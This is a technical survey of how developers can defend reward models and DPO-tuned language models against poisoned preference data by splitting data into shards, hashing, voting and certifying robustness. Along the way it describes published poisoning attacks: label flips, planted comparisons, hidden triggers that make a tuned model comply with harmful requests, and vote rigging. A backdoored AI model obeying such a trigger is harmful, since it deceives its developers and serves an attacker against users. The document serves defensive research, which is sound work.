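# Partitioned training and reward-model ensembles as defenses against poisoned preference data

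## Preference data, poisoning, and the idea of splitting the data

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, then tune it to give answers that people like. Much of this tuning uses preference data, which consists of comparisons. Each comparison contains a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. In preference poisoning, an attacker plants or alters comparisons to make the tuned model behave as the attacker wants. Partitioned training is a defense in which the developer splits the comparisons into disjoint parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines the models' outputs. A few bad comparisons can then affect only a few of the models.

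### From comparisons to a tuned model

Most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that a person prefers $y$ to another response $z$ with probability

$$\Pr(y \succ z \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 gives a coin toss, and a gap of 2 gives the better response an 88% chance. A reward model is a model that learns to supply these scores, usually a language model whose last layer puts out a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing

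$$L(r) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $y^+$ is the response with the "better" label, $y^-$ is the other one, and the sum runs over all comparisons.

Suppose the reward model already scores the better response higher by a gap $d$. Under this loss, a correct label widens the gap with a gradient of size $1-\sigma(d)$ with respect to $d$, and a wrong label narrows it with a gradient of size $\sigma(d)$. The wrong label's gradient is $e^d$ times larger, so at a gap of 2 one wrong label cancels about seven correct ones on the same pair. But the gradient's size never exceeds 1, and a single wrong label in a large dataset usually has little effect. An attacker can do more damage by choosing which labels to corrupt.

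The policy is the language model that writes the responses. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The aim is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

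Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before this stage, and the KL term measures how far $\pi$ has drifted from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A smaller $\beta$ allows more drift and magnifies mistakes in the scores. At the optimum, a score advantage of $g$ multiplies the odds of a response over its rival by $e^{g/\beta}$, so with $\beta = 0.1$, an undeserved advantage of half a point multiplies those odds by about 150.

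Best-of-n selection is a simpler way to use the same scores. The policy generates n candidate responses to a prompt, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. A developer can do this at answer time, leaving the policy unchanged, or during training, fine-tuning the policy on the selected responses. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used it in training, with 32 candidates per prompt and three rounds of selection and fine-tuning.

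DPO, or direct preference optimization, has no separate reward model. The derivation is short, and Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, give a compact version. The policy that maximizes the objective above is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of any gap between two responses to that prompt. Putting the gap into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves a loss in the policy alone:

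$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

A developer using reward models can split the data among several of them, each needing little compute to train, and still produce a single policy. DPO has no separate reward models to combine, so splitting the data means training several complete policies.

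### Who can plant comparisons, and how

Preferences have no correct answers to check against, so an odd label may come from a saboteur or from someone with unusual taste. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that even manual screening cannot reliably separate the two. It describes attackers using fake accounts, submitting answers through malware on a real user's device, bribing annotators, or getting themselves hired, directly or through an outsourcing firm. The workforces are large and hard to monitor. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that OpenAI uses thousands of contractors and that several lost their jobs for having AI do the work. This was a failure of quality control rather than an attack, but it suggests that a company may know little about where its labels come from.

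Poisoned data can also enter through public datasets, which many developers download to save the cost of collecting comparisons, or through outside suppliers who sell them. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, note that a model's owner usually lacks the full history of its preference data. Ordinary users can also influence a model if the company trains on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that a user who can only prompt and vote can get false facts and insecure coding habits into a model. Their main tests used only 200 malicious examples, but these made up 10% of the 2,000 training examples. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) showed in simulation that planted votes can also move a model up a public leaderboard, where no training is involved.

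What an attacker can change depends on how they reach the data. Flipping a label changes which response counts as better but leaves the texts and the number of comparisons unchanged. Kusaka and colleagues consider this the most realistic case, because an annotator normally controls only the label. Someone who adds a new comparison to a public dataset can write the prompt and both responses. The user in the tests by Hillel and colleagues falls between these two cases, choosing the prompt and the vote while the model writes the responses.

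An attacker may want triggered behavior, which can come from flips or insertions. The model behaves normally until a prompt contains a certain phrase, the trigger, so ordinary testing is a poor safeguard. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) corrupted up to 10% of a dataset to plant a trigger and found that the reward models kept their accuracy on clean test comparisons.

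### How much bad data it takes

Poisoning a small share of the preference data has often been enough to change a model's behavior, but the share needed depends heavily on the training method. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that corrupting 2% of the comparisons made a DPO-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters comply with every harmful test request that contained the trigger. Corrupting 5% had almost no effect when training used a reward model and PPO instead. In their 2025 benchmark, Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of a dataset to try to make 22 models name a chosen brand or political topic. The average effect ranged from under 1 percentage point to about 82, and larger models were not reliably safer. In earlier work, Rando and Tramèr cut a reward model's accuracy under the trigger from 75% to 44% by poisoning 0.5% of the data,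 but needed about 5% to carry the behavior into the final policy. Baumgärtner and colleagues made a model express their chosen opinions with 1 to 5%, and Wu and colleagues reached nearly 100% success with 0.3% in their most extreme case.

Random labeling errors are far less harmful than targeted flips. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that halving a reward model's average score gap took random swaps of about 16% of the labels for one model and about 33% for another. So a dataset that tolerates many annotation errors may still be vulnerable to a few well-chosen flips. Published attacks may also use more flips than they need. Kusaka and colleagues proved that an attacker can often replace an existing set of flips with a smaller one that yields the same reward model, and the reduction is largest when the dataset is big relative to the number of features the reward model uses.

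It is less clear whether an attacker needs a share of the data or a fixed number of items. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied DPO for a simple class of policies whose scores are linear in fixed features. Each flipped preference label shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, so the attacker needs enough flips to cancel the clean data's pull away from the target policy. They also cite a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that the number of inserted comparisons must grow in proportion to the dataset. But Hillel and colleagues cite 2025 work by Souly and colleagues in which the absolute number of malicious examples mattered and their share did not. Both results could plausibly hold, because steering a whole policy requires outweighing the honest comparisons that disagree, while a rare trigger appears in almost no honest comparisons,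 so little of the clean data counteracts it. If so, adding more clean data would do little to dilute an attack that uses a rare trigger.

### Five models instead of one

Suppose we split 1,000 comparisons into five parts of 200, called shards, and train one reward model on each. These models are the members of the ensemble. Given a prompt and two responses, A and B, each member votes for the response it scores higher. In this example, all five vote for A when the data is clean.

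If an attacker plants one bad comparison, it lands in only one shard, say the third. In the worst case, the attacker then controls the third member's vote completely. The other four members never train on the bad comparison, so if the developer fixes the training procedure, including random seeds, they come out exactly as they would have without the attack. A still wins by four votes to one, however clever the attack is. An ordinary ensemble offers no such protection, because all five members train on all 1,000 comparisons, including the bad one.

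This protection is limited. Three bad comparisons in three different shards give the attacker the majority, and if the clean vote had been three to two, one could have been enough. A theorem gives the number of bad comparisons that the vote withstands as a function of the vote margin, which is the winning option's lead over the runner-up. Splitting the data also leaves each member with 200 comparisons to learn from, where a single model would have had 1,000.

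In one attack, Baumgärtner and colleagues inserted 3,500 comparisons into a public dataset of about 349,000, which is only 1%. If each of them fell into a different shard and spoiled the member trained on it, the ensemble would need more than 7,000 members to outvote the spoiled ones, even if all the others agreed. Each member would then have about 50 comparisons to learn from. Splitting the data by single comparisons therefore works much better against an attacker who controls a handful of comparisons than against one who controls a percentage of the dataset.

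A defense that withstands $k$ bad items does not cover every way of corrupting a model. The ensemble's members usually all start from the same base model, so poison already in that model reaches every one of them. Sanderson and colleagues found that corrupting both the reward model's data and the earlier fine-tuning data could succeed where corrupting either alone did not. A data collector can also steer a model without a single false label. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studied a collector who uses annotators' past judgments to decide who judges which item, while everyone answers honestly and keeps the same workload. In one test on chatbot safety ratings, the share of new items that the trained model flagged as unsafe rose from 16% to 72%; in another it rose only from 0 to 5%. These were ratings of single responses, not comparisons, but the difficulty would carry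 over, because a defense against bad items does not help when none of the items is bad.

### Proof and measurement

A developer can support a claim of robustness by running known attacks and reporting how often they succeed, or by proving something about every attack up to a given size. This maximum size is the budget, the number $k$ of bad contributions that the defense is meant to withstand. A certificate is a proof that one particular output stays the same under every attack within the budget.

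Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, prove certificates for text generated by models trained on shards. They also report that splitting and voting cut the success of practical attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. The second result is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks they ran. There is reason for caution, because Wu and colleagues tested whether leading defenses against other kinds of poisoning also work on preference flips and found none consistently effective.

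A certificate guarantees only that an attack of the size it covers would not change one output on one input, and that output may still be bad. It also assumes that one bad comparison can completely corrupt an ensemble member, which is unlikely in practice because a single label has a bounded influence on training. An ensemble may well withstand attacks much larger than its certificates cover, but only testing can show that.

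The theory comes mostly from image classification and offline reinforcement learning. Ghitu and Wicker build on Deep Partition Aggregation, Levine and Feizi's 2020 method for classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. Generated text is harder to certify because each token (a word or piece of a word) depends on the ones before it and the number of possible answers is enormous. Certificates also exist for offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from a fixed log of past behavior. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives guarantees for both single actions and the total reward a system collects.

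Direct work on preference data is recent and sparse. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) applied a certification method to reward learning, but with a linear model on fixed text features, trained on helpfulness scores that arrive over time. In February 2026, Ghitu and Wicker knew of little certified work on text generation. In October, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) still reported that, for tuning on a fixed set of comparisons, researchers had built defenses against random label noise but hardly any against an attacker who deliberately chooses the labels.

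## Splitting the data: what counts as one bad contribution

Before splitting the data, a developer has to choose a unit that will never be divided between shards. The budget $k$ counts these units, so the choice determines what the guarantee means. Nine bad contributions could be nine comparisons or all the comparisons from nine people, and one person may label thousands.

### Comparison, prompt, annotator or supplier

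Suppose 100 annotators, one of them an attacker, each label 2,000 comparisons, and the developer splits the 200,000 comparisons into 20 shards of 10,000. If the developer assigns each comparison to a shard separately, the attacker's bad labels spread over all 20 shards, about 100 in each. Every model in the ensemble has trained on some of them, so no certificate applies. The split doesn't dilute the poison either, since it makes up about 1% of every shard, the same as in the whole dataset.

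If the developer keeps each annotator's work together, all 2,000 bad labels land in one shard. They make up 20% of that shard and may well corrupt the member trained on it, but the other 19 members never train on them. If all 20 members would agree when trained on clean data, the majority vote withstands nine such annotators, because at least eleven members are unaffected.

A guarantee that tolerates nine bad annotators also tolerates nine bad comparisons, since those come from at most nine annotators. A guarantee counted in comparisons doesn't carry over to annotators, because one annotator can supply many comparisons. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same problem in federated learning, where many phones or organizations (clients) jointly train a model without handing over their data. Defenses that count bad examples fail there, because a single malicious client can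 corrupt as many of its own examples as it likes. FLCert divides the clients into groups, trains one model per group and takes a vote. On handwritten digits, with 1,000 clients and 500 groups, it provably classified 81% of test images correctly even with 100 malicious clients, a tenth of the total. But a model can learn to read digits from very little data, and preferences are probably harder to learn.

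Some developers may want a unit larger than a comparison but smaller than an annotator's full set of comparisons. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied partitioning to offline reinforcement learning and kept each trajectory, the log of one complete episode, in a single shard. The closest equivalent in preference data is a conversation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset. A crowdworker wrote a message, chose between two responses and continued the conversation from the chosen one. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons, all from the same person and with overlapping text, so it makes sense to keep them in one shard.

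It is often impossible to keep both prompts and annotators whole. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released 233,319 comparisons. In more than 2,500 cases, at least ten annotators judged the same prompt and responses. Keeping both prompts and annotators whole would put all of a prompt's annotators in the same shard, along with everyone who shares another prompt with them, so most of the dataset could end up in one shard. The developer therefore has to decide whether to worry more about a bad annotator or about someone who plants many comparisons around one prompt in a dataset with no reliable record of who contributed what.

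Splitting by annotator also makes the shards uneven. Early in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data. If that share held for all of Anthropic's roughly 162,000 comparisons, each supplied about 6,500 on average. Assigning these 20 people at random to 20 shards would leave about seven shards with none of them, and the models trained on those shards would have to learn from the small amount of data supplied by everyone else. Each model would also learn the preferences of only a few people. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so models trained on different people might often disagree even without an attack, which would shrink the vote margin.

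Ghitu and Wicker split HH-RLHF into 20 shards and reported certificates for budgets of up to nine items. One prolific crowdworker could contribute hundreds of times that many.

The supplier is a natural unit if the worry is a compromised company, but each developer has few suppliers. SOMO, a Dutch research organization, linked Amazon to 18 outside data-work firms and Google and Microsoft to 15 each. A developer with 15 suppliers can have at most 15 shards, and even a unanimous vote withstands at most seven bad suppliers.

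Developers can also keep sources apart without training a complete model on each. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) describes "source-based learning", which computes a separate training gradient for each source and combines the gradients with a rule that limits outliers. A source with a million bad examples still supplies only one gradient. Training one reward model per labeler and taking the median uses a similar idea. In both cases, the protection depends on how much a model can learn from an honest source. *The poison of dimensionality* estimates that the data of an honest source with $N$ examples are weaker than an optimized poison by a factor of about $\sqrt{N/D}$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions of the model, so sources with little data are easy to overpower.

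### Assigning each unit to a shard

Suppose the developer deals comparisons into five shards like cards. An attacker who adds one comparison at the top of the list pushes every other comparison into the next shard, and all five members change. To prevent this, Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use a hash, a fixed function that turns an item into a number. With $m$ shards, item $u$ goes to shard

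$$h(u) \bmod m,$$

the remainder after dividing its hash by $m$. The hash depends only on the item itself, so adding, removing or reordering other items moves nothing. For an annotator, $u$ can be an account number. Cao and colleagues hash the user ID that each client receives at registration, because clients cannot change it later to move to another group.

A label flip can change two ensemble members instead of one if the hash that assigns comparisons to shards includes the label. The flip can then move the comparison to a different shard, so one member loses a comparison and another gains a bad one. If the label is left out, the comparison stays in its shard and only one member changes. This is easy to get wrong with preference data, because many datasets have no separate label and store the preferred response first. A flip swaps the two responses, which changes a hash of the whole record.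 The developer can prevent this by putting the responses in a fixed order, such as alphabetical, before hashing them.

Many certificates measure the attack by the symmetric difference between the clean dataset $D$ and the poisoned dataset $D'$, the number of items that are in one but not the other:

$$|D \,\triangle\, D'| = |D \setminus D'| + |D' \setminus D|.$$

Adding a comparison counts as one change. Replacing one counts as two, because it removes the old comparison and adds a new one, possibly in a different shard. Flipping a comparison's label also counts as two, even when it affects only one ensemble member.

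| Attack | Symmetric difference | Members affected |
|---|---|---|
| Add or remove one comparison | 1 | 1 |
| Replace one comparison | 2 | Up to 2 |
| Flip one label, with the label in the hash | 2 | Up to 2 |
| Flip one label, with the label left out of the hash | 2 | 1 |
| One annotator flips 2,000 labels, with only the annotator's ID in the hash | 4,000 | 1 |

A budget of nine in symmetric difference covers nine added comparisons but only four flips. If the hash leaves out the label, the same vote withstands nine flips. A reviewer who reads "robust to nine changes" should check which kind of change the developer means.

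### Can the attacker choose the shard?

Levine and Feizi hashed an image by adding up its pixel values, so anyone could manipulate the hash by changing a few pixels. Aiming bad items at particular shards doesn't defeat the split, because the certificate already covers the case where every bad item lands in a different shard and completely corrupts the member trained on it. If an attacker adds nine comparisons to a dataset with 20 shards, random assignment would put them in about seven different shards on average. Choosing the shards raises that to nine, which the certificate already allows for.

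Outside the worst case, the choice of assignment method can matter a lot. Suppose it takes 50 bad comparisons to flip one member's vote. An attacker with 550 who knows the assignment could put 50 in each of 11 shards and win the vote. Random assignment would put about 27 in each of the 20 shards, probably too few to flip any member. Hiding the assignment doesn't enlarge the certificate, but it takes little effort and may make real attacks much harder.

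Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, dispute the common assumption that attackers can easily target a shard. They multiply each input value by a random weight and sum the results modulo a large prime. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can't predict the shard. With two independent sets of weights on about 1.28 million images, the chance of any two images sharing a hash was about $10^{-17}$. For text, a standard cryptographic hash with a secret key would serve the same purpose. The developer should keep the key secret at least until data collection ends. If the hash of an account number were public, an attacker could open many accounts and use only those in the desired shards.

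### Making each member depend only on its shard

Ordinary training uses random starting weights and a random order of examples, so even a member with a clean shard could come out differently after an attack. To prevent this, Levine and Feizi sort the items in each shard before training, so that arrival order has no effect, and fix the random seed. They use a different seed for each shard because a shared seed tended to make the members err on the same inputs. In one test on digits with 3,000 shards, separate seeds raised the ensemble's accuracy from 91.6% to 93.9%.

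Large training runs on graphics processors are often hard to repeat exactly, even with fixed seeds. I don't think this ruins the argument as long as the randomness is independent of the data, because the attacker still has no influence on a member with a clean shard. But the developer can no longer check this by retraining that member and comparing the weights.

Small calculations shared across shards can also break the separation between them. The image-training code that Levine and Feizi adapted scaled its inputs with constants computed from the whole dataset, even when it trained on a small subset. One bad image could therefore slightly change every member, so Levine and Feizi computed the constants separately for each shard. In preference training, the same problem could come from a length cutoff or quality filter calculated on all comparisons, or from a number of training steps based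 on the size of the full dataset.

### Sharing the text but not the labels

When attackers can change only labels, every member can safely learn from all the images, as long as it uses only the labels in its own shard. Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised variant works this way. The developer first trains one model on all the images, without labels, to learn useful features, and then trains a small classifier on those features for each shard. The first step takes the most compute, but it happens only once. Because the attacker can't add or remove images, the developer can also sort them and divide them evenly among the shards instead of assigning them by hash.

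The benefit was large on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. With 1,000 shards, each member had only 50 labels, yet the ensemble reached 89% accuracy, and at least half of the test images were provably safe against 392 label flips. Without the shared images, accuracy was 44.5%, so fewer than half of the test images could be certified as correct.

The equivalent for preference data would be to share all prompts and responses but split the "better" labels. The developer could train a language model on the shared text, freeze it, and fit a separate scoring layer to each shard's labels. The gain would probably be smaller than on CIFAR-10, because the members already start from a language model trained on a lot of text.

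This variant is safe only if the attacker cannot influence the text. It would suit a fixed list of prompts and responses that the developer sends out for labeling, but not a public dataset to which strangers can add comparisons, since one planted text would reach every member. HH-RLHF doesn't meet the condition either, because crowdworkers wrote the prompts and their choices determined which response the conversation continued from. Even an annotator who could only choose between responses would therefore have affected the text of later comparisons.

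### How a split fails

#### Near-duplicates and several accounts

A hash usually sends two copies of a comparison to different shards if they differ by even a comma. If a supplier sells 30 lightly edited versions of one bad comparison, a developer who counts them as one bad contribution underestimates the attack. Searching for similar text across shards will often reveal the copies. Standardizing spacing and punctuation before hashing helps keep simple copies in the same shard. Grouping comparisons by similarity is riskier, because a planted comparison that resembles two groups could merge them and move honest comparisons to another shard.

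Splitting by annotator has a similar weakness, because separate accounts do not always belong to separate people. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts on AI-training platforms such as Outlier. Workers rent or buy accounts registered in richer countries, where the pay is higher, and hide their location by using home internet connections there. One man who managed a team told the reporters that Outlier had blocked his 40 accounts. These workers wanted pay, and the reporters did not describe any poisoning. But if one attacker controlled 40 accounts and a hash spread them over 20 shards, about 17 shards would contain at least one.

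The developer can't detect such an attack from the votes, because if most members have learned the same bad behavior, they agree and the vote margin is large. The developer has to check the accounts for shared payment details or devices, or for unusual choices that the same group of accounts keeps making. Several people sharing one account don't cause this problem, because the split treats them as one contributor and keeps all their work in one shard.

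#### A poisoned starting point

Besides the base model, the members often share a supervised fine-tuning stage, in which that model learns from example answers. Splitting the comparisons does not protect against poisoning of either. Ghitu and Wicker state that their certificates cover only manipulation of the preference data.

A developer can look for this by testing each member separately, along with the model they all started from. If a trigger works on only one or two members, their shards are the likely source. If it works on all of them and on the starting model, the poison came in earlier. If it works on all of them but not on the starting model, either most shards contain bad preference data or poison from the two stages works in combination, as in the attack that Sanderson and colleagues tested. These tests help only if the developer has some idea what the trigger is.

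The developer could extend the guarantee to the supervised stage by splitting its data too. If the same people write example answers and label comparisons, the developer should use one hash of each person's ID to assign both kinds of work, so that a bad annotator still affects only one member. Each member would then need its own supervised training, on less data. Splitting the base model's training data as well would require training many base models, which is far too expensive for most developers.

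#### Settings chosen on pooled data

Developers usually try several learning rates and keep the one that works best on held-out comparisons. If those comparisons come from the same pool as the training data, a few bad ones could change the chosen rate and therefore every member of the ensemble. This is a gap in the proof, though probably a small danger in practice. If the developer tries eight learning rates, an attacker who can affect only that choice can at most switch the developer from one of eight ensembles to another. The developer could close the gap by fixing the settings in advance or tuning them on separate, trusted data. Another option, which takes more compute, is to train all eight ensembles and certify an output only if the certificate holds for every one. To test for the problem, the developer can repeat the selection with each shard left out in turn and check whether the chosen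 setting changes.

#### Later rounds of data

Many developers collect preferences in rounds, with the newest policy writing the responses that people compare. In the last phase of the HH-RLHF project, Anthropic updated these policies about once a week for roughly five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons. If an attacker poisons the policy in the first round, that policy will write some of the responses in the second. Honest annotators then compare these responses, and the hash spreads the comparisons over all the shards. A few planted comparisons can therefore change thousands of later ones, and the guarantee for the first round does not cover this new data.

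One sign would be a phrase or opinion that becomes more common in every shard's responses from round to round. Comparing them with an earlier, trusted policy's responses to the same prompts would make this drift easier to notice. To contain the damage, the developer could use a separate policy to generate each member's responses for the next round and keep the resulting comparisons in that member's shard. Each annotator must also stay with one shard, or one bad annotator could affect several members.

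*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) proposes splitting data by the time of collection instead. It proves that the vote withstands attacks that began recently enough or were short enough, whatever they changed during that time. This could help against a supplier who was compromised for a month. Splitting by time suits repeated rounds less well, because a policy poisoned by a week-long attack can keep writing bad responses long after the attack ends, which may affect the data from every later week.

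## Counting votes: how many bad comparisons the ensemble provably withstands

When each bad unit can affect only one member, proving how many bad units a vote withstands requires little more than counting. Levine and Feizi proved the basic theorem for image classifiers, but it holds for any ensemble whose members each pick one option from a list, including reward models that choose between responses.

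### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the members trained on a dataset $D$ vote on one input and option A wins. Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for option $c$, and let $t_c$ be 1 if $c$ would win a tie with A, and 0 if A would. Then A still wins after any attack that adds or removes at most $k$ items in total, as long as

$$k \le \left\lfloor \frac{n_A - \max_{c \neq A}\,(n_c + t_c)}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

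where the brackets mean rounding down. Apart from ties and rounding, the right-hand side is half the vote margin.

To prove it, take any dataset $D'$ that differs from $D$ by at most $k$ items. The hash sends each of those items to one shard, so at most $k$ shards differ. A member whose shard is the same in both datasets comes out the same, so at most $k$ members vote differently. A member that switches from A to a rival $c$ takes one vote from A and gives one to $c$, which shrinks A's lead over $c$ by two. No other switch shrinks it by more than one. If $n'$ counts the votes after the attack, then for every rival $c$

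$$n'_A - n'_c \;\ge\; n_A - n_c - 2k \;\ge\; t_c.$$

So A either leads $c$ or ties with it and wins the tie.

Suppose 21 reward models compare responses A and B and vote 17 to 4 that A is better. The margin is 13, and half of that, rounded down, is six. If six models switch from A to B, A still wins 11 to 10. If a seventh switches, B wins 11 to 10.

In a two-way vote, each honest dissenter reduces the number of changed members the ensemble can withstand by one. With 21 members, a unanimous vote withstands ten changed members, and a vote of 20 to 1 withstands nine. The four members that preferred B on the original data therefore weakened the certificate as much as four members changed by an attacker would have. The certificate is largest when the vote is unanimous, at about half the number of members.

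If one bad comparison can change any member's vote, seven well-placed ones reverse the verdict, so a developer can't prove from the votes alone that the ensemble withstands seven or more. Analyzing the members themselves can sometimes prove a higher number. If it took three flipped comparisons to change each member's vote, for example, the attacker would need 21. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) proved higher numbers this way for image classifiers in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*.

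### From members to comparisons

The developer still has to convert six members into a number of bad contributions. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule that applies to any kind of unit an attacker might corrupt. If one corrupted unit can change at most $r$ shards, then $k$ corrupted units change at most $rk$ members, and the verdict withstands them as long as $rk$ stays within the theorem's limit.

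The 17-to-4 verdict therefore withstands six added or removed comparisons but only three replaced ones, since a replacement can change two shards. It withstands six label flips if the hash leaves out the label, but only three if the hash includes it, because a flipped comparison can then move to another shard. Mixed attacks count toward the same limit of six changed shards, so two replacements and two additions can reach it. If each annotator's comparisons all go to one shard, the limit is six annotators rather than six comparisons.

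The proof by Gosch and colleagues also covers the case where part of the data is trusted. All members may use that part, and the hash may depend on it, as long as no possibly poisoned item affects which partition another such item is assigned to. Members can therefore share prompts and responses without losing the guarantee when attackers can change only the labels.

A two-way vote can tie only when the number of members is even, and the tie-breaking rule can then change the budget by one. Suppose 20 members vote 16 to 4 for A. After six switches the vote is 10 to 10, so the verdict withstands six changed members if A wins ties and five if B does. Ghitu and Wicker require a margin of at least $2k+1$, which is enough to withstand $k$ changes whichever option wins ties. With their 20 shards, even a unanimous vote then withstands only nine changes. Levine and Feizi gave ties to the class with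 the lower number. Responses have no class numbers, so a developer needs another fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, and should also apply it when a single reward model gives two responses the same score.

### The original results on images

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The last column of the table gives the number of training images that could be added or removed while the predictions for at least half of the test images stayed the same. A test image counted toward that half only if it was classified correctly.

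| Data | Training images | Shards | Average accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood by half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
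| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

No earlier method had certified deep networks against added and removed images, so these numbers were an advance, but they were small except on the digits. Nine images are about 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 training set, while 509 are about 0.8% of the digits. Using more shards raised the guarantee only on the digits. On the other two datasets, it made the members so inaccurate that the vote margins shrank, even though the theoretical maximum rose.

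The digit results also overstate how many changes an ensemble would withstand on preference data. With ten classes, wrong votes are spread over nine digits, so the right digit can have a large lead even when barely half of the members choose it. With two responses, every wrong vote goes to the same rival, so members that are right 49.5% of the time would be useless. With 1,200 members at 77% accuracy, the right response would lead by about 650 votes on average, enough to withstand about 320 changes, compared with 448 for the digits in the table.

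The guarantees were larger against label flips alone, with all members sharing the unlabeled images. Predictions for at least half of the test images were guaranteed to withstand 645 flips on the digits and 176 on the traffic signs. An earlier method by Rosenfeld and colleagues guaranteed fewer than 200 on the digits.

Levine and Feizi's most extreme result was for a two-way choice, telling ones from sevens. They grouped the 13,007 training images into two clusters without using labels, then gave each ensemble member a single labeled image. The member applied that image's label to everything in the same cluster and the other label to everything in the other cluster. The vote was right on 95.5% of the test images, and every correct answer withstood 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of all the labels. So a vote can survive an attacker who controls nearly half the labels if one label is enough to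 train a useful member. A single comparison seems unlikely to teach a reward model that much about what people prefer.

### Run-Off Election: a second vote between the two leaders

When there are more than two options, a plain vote wastes information. Each reward model scores every option, but only its top choice counts, so members whose top choice is neither of the two leaders don't help decide between them. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses two rounds. Each member first votes for the option it scored highest, then votes again for whichever of the two leaders it scored higher.

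Suppose 21 reward models choose among responses A, B and C, and ties go to the earlier letter.

| Members | First choice | A or B? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | A | A | A |
| 5 | B | B | A |
| 2 | B | B | C |
| 5 | C | A | C |

In the first round, A gets nine votes, B seven and C five. A plain vote would end there and withstand only one changed member, because if two of A's voters switched to B, B would win nine to seven. In the run-off between A and B, the five members that had voted for C all prefer A, so A wins 14 to 7.

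A larger lead in the second round does not settle the matter, because the attacker can now interfere in either round. The certificate has to cover each way of beating A:

1. B can win the run-off. Four members must switch from A to B, which makes it 11 to 10 for B.
2. B and C can both overtake A in the first round, so that A never reaches the run-off. Three switches are enough. If one of A's voters moves to B and two move to C, A has six votes, B eight and C seven.
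3. C can take B's place in the run-off and then beat A. Two members that switch from B to C put C in second place, but C loses to A by 14 to 7 on the original votes and needs four changed members to win. Those four can include the two that switched from B, so this takes four in all. Here the attacker starts by taking votes away from the runner-up.

The cheapest attack takes three members, so the verdict withstands two, twice as many as under a plain vote.

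The second calculation is the hardest in general, because the attacker has to divide the effort between two rivals. Let $i$ and $j$ be A's first-round leads over the two rivals, each increased by one if A wins ties with that rival. Each member that switches from A to one of them cuts the lead over that rival by two and the lead over the other by one. If $f(i,j)$ is the number of switches needed to wipe out both leads, then

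$$f(i,j) = 1 + \min\{f(i-1,\,j-2),\; f(i-2,\,j-1)\}$$

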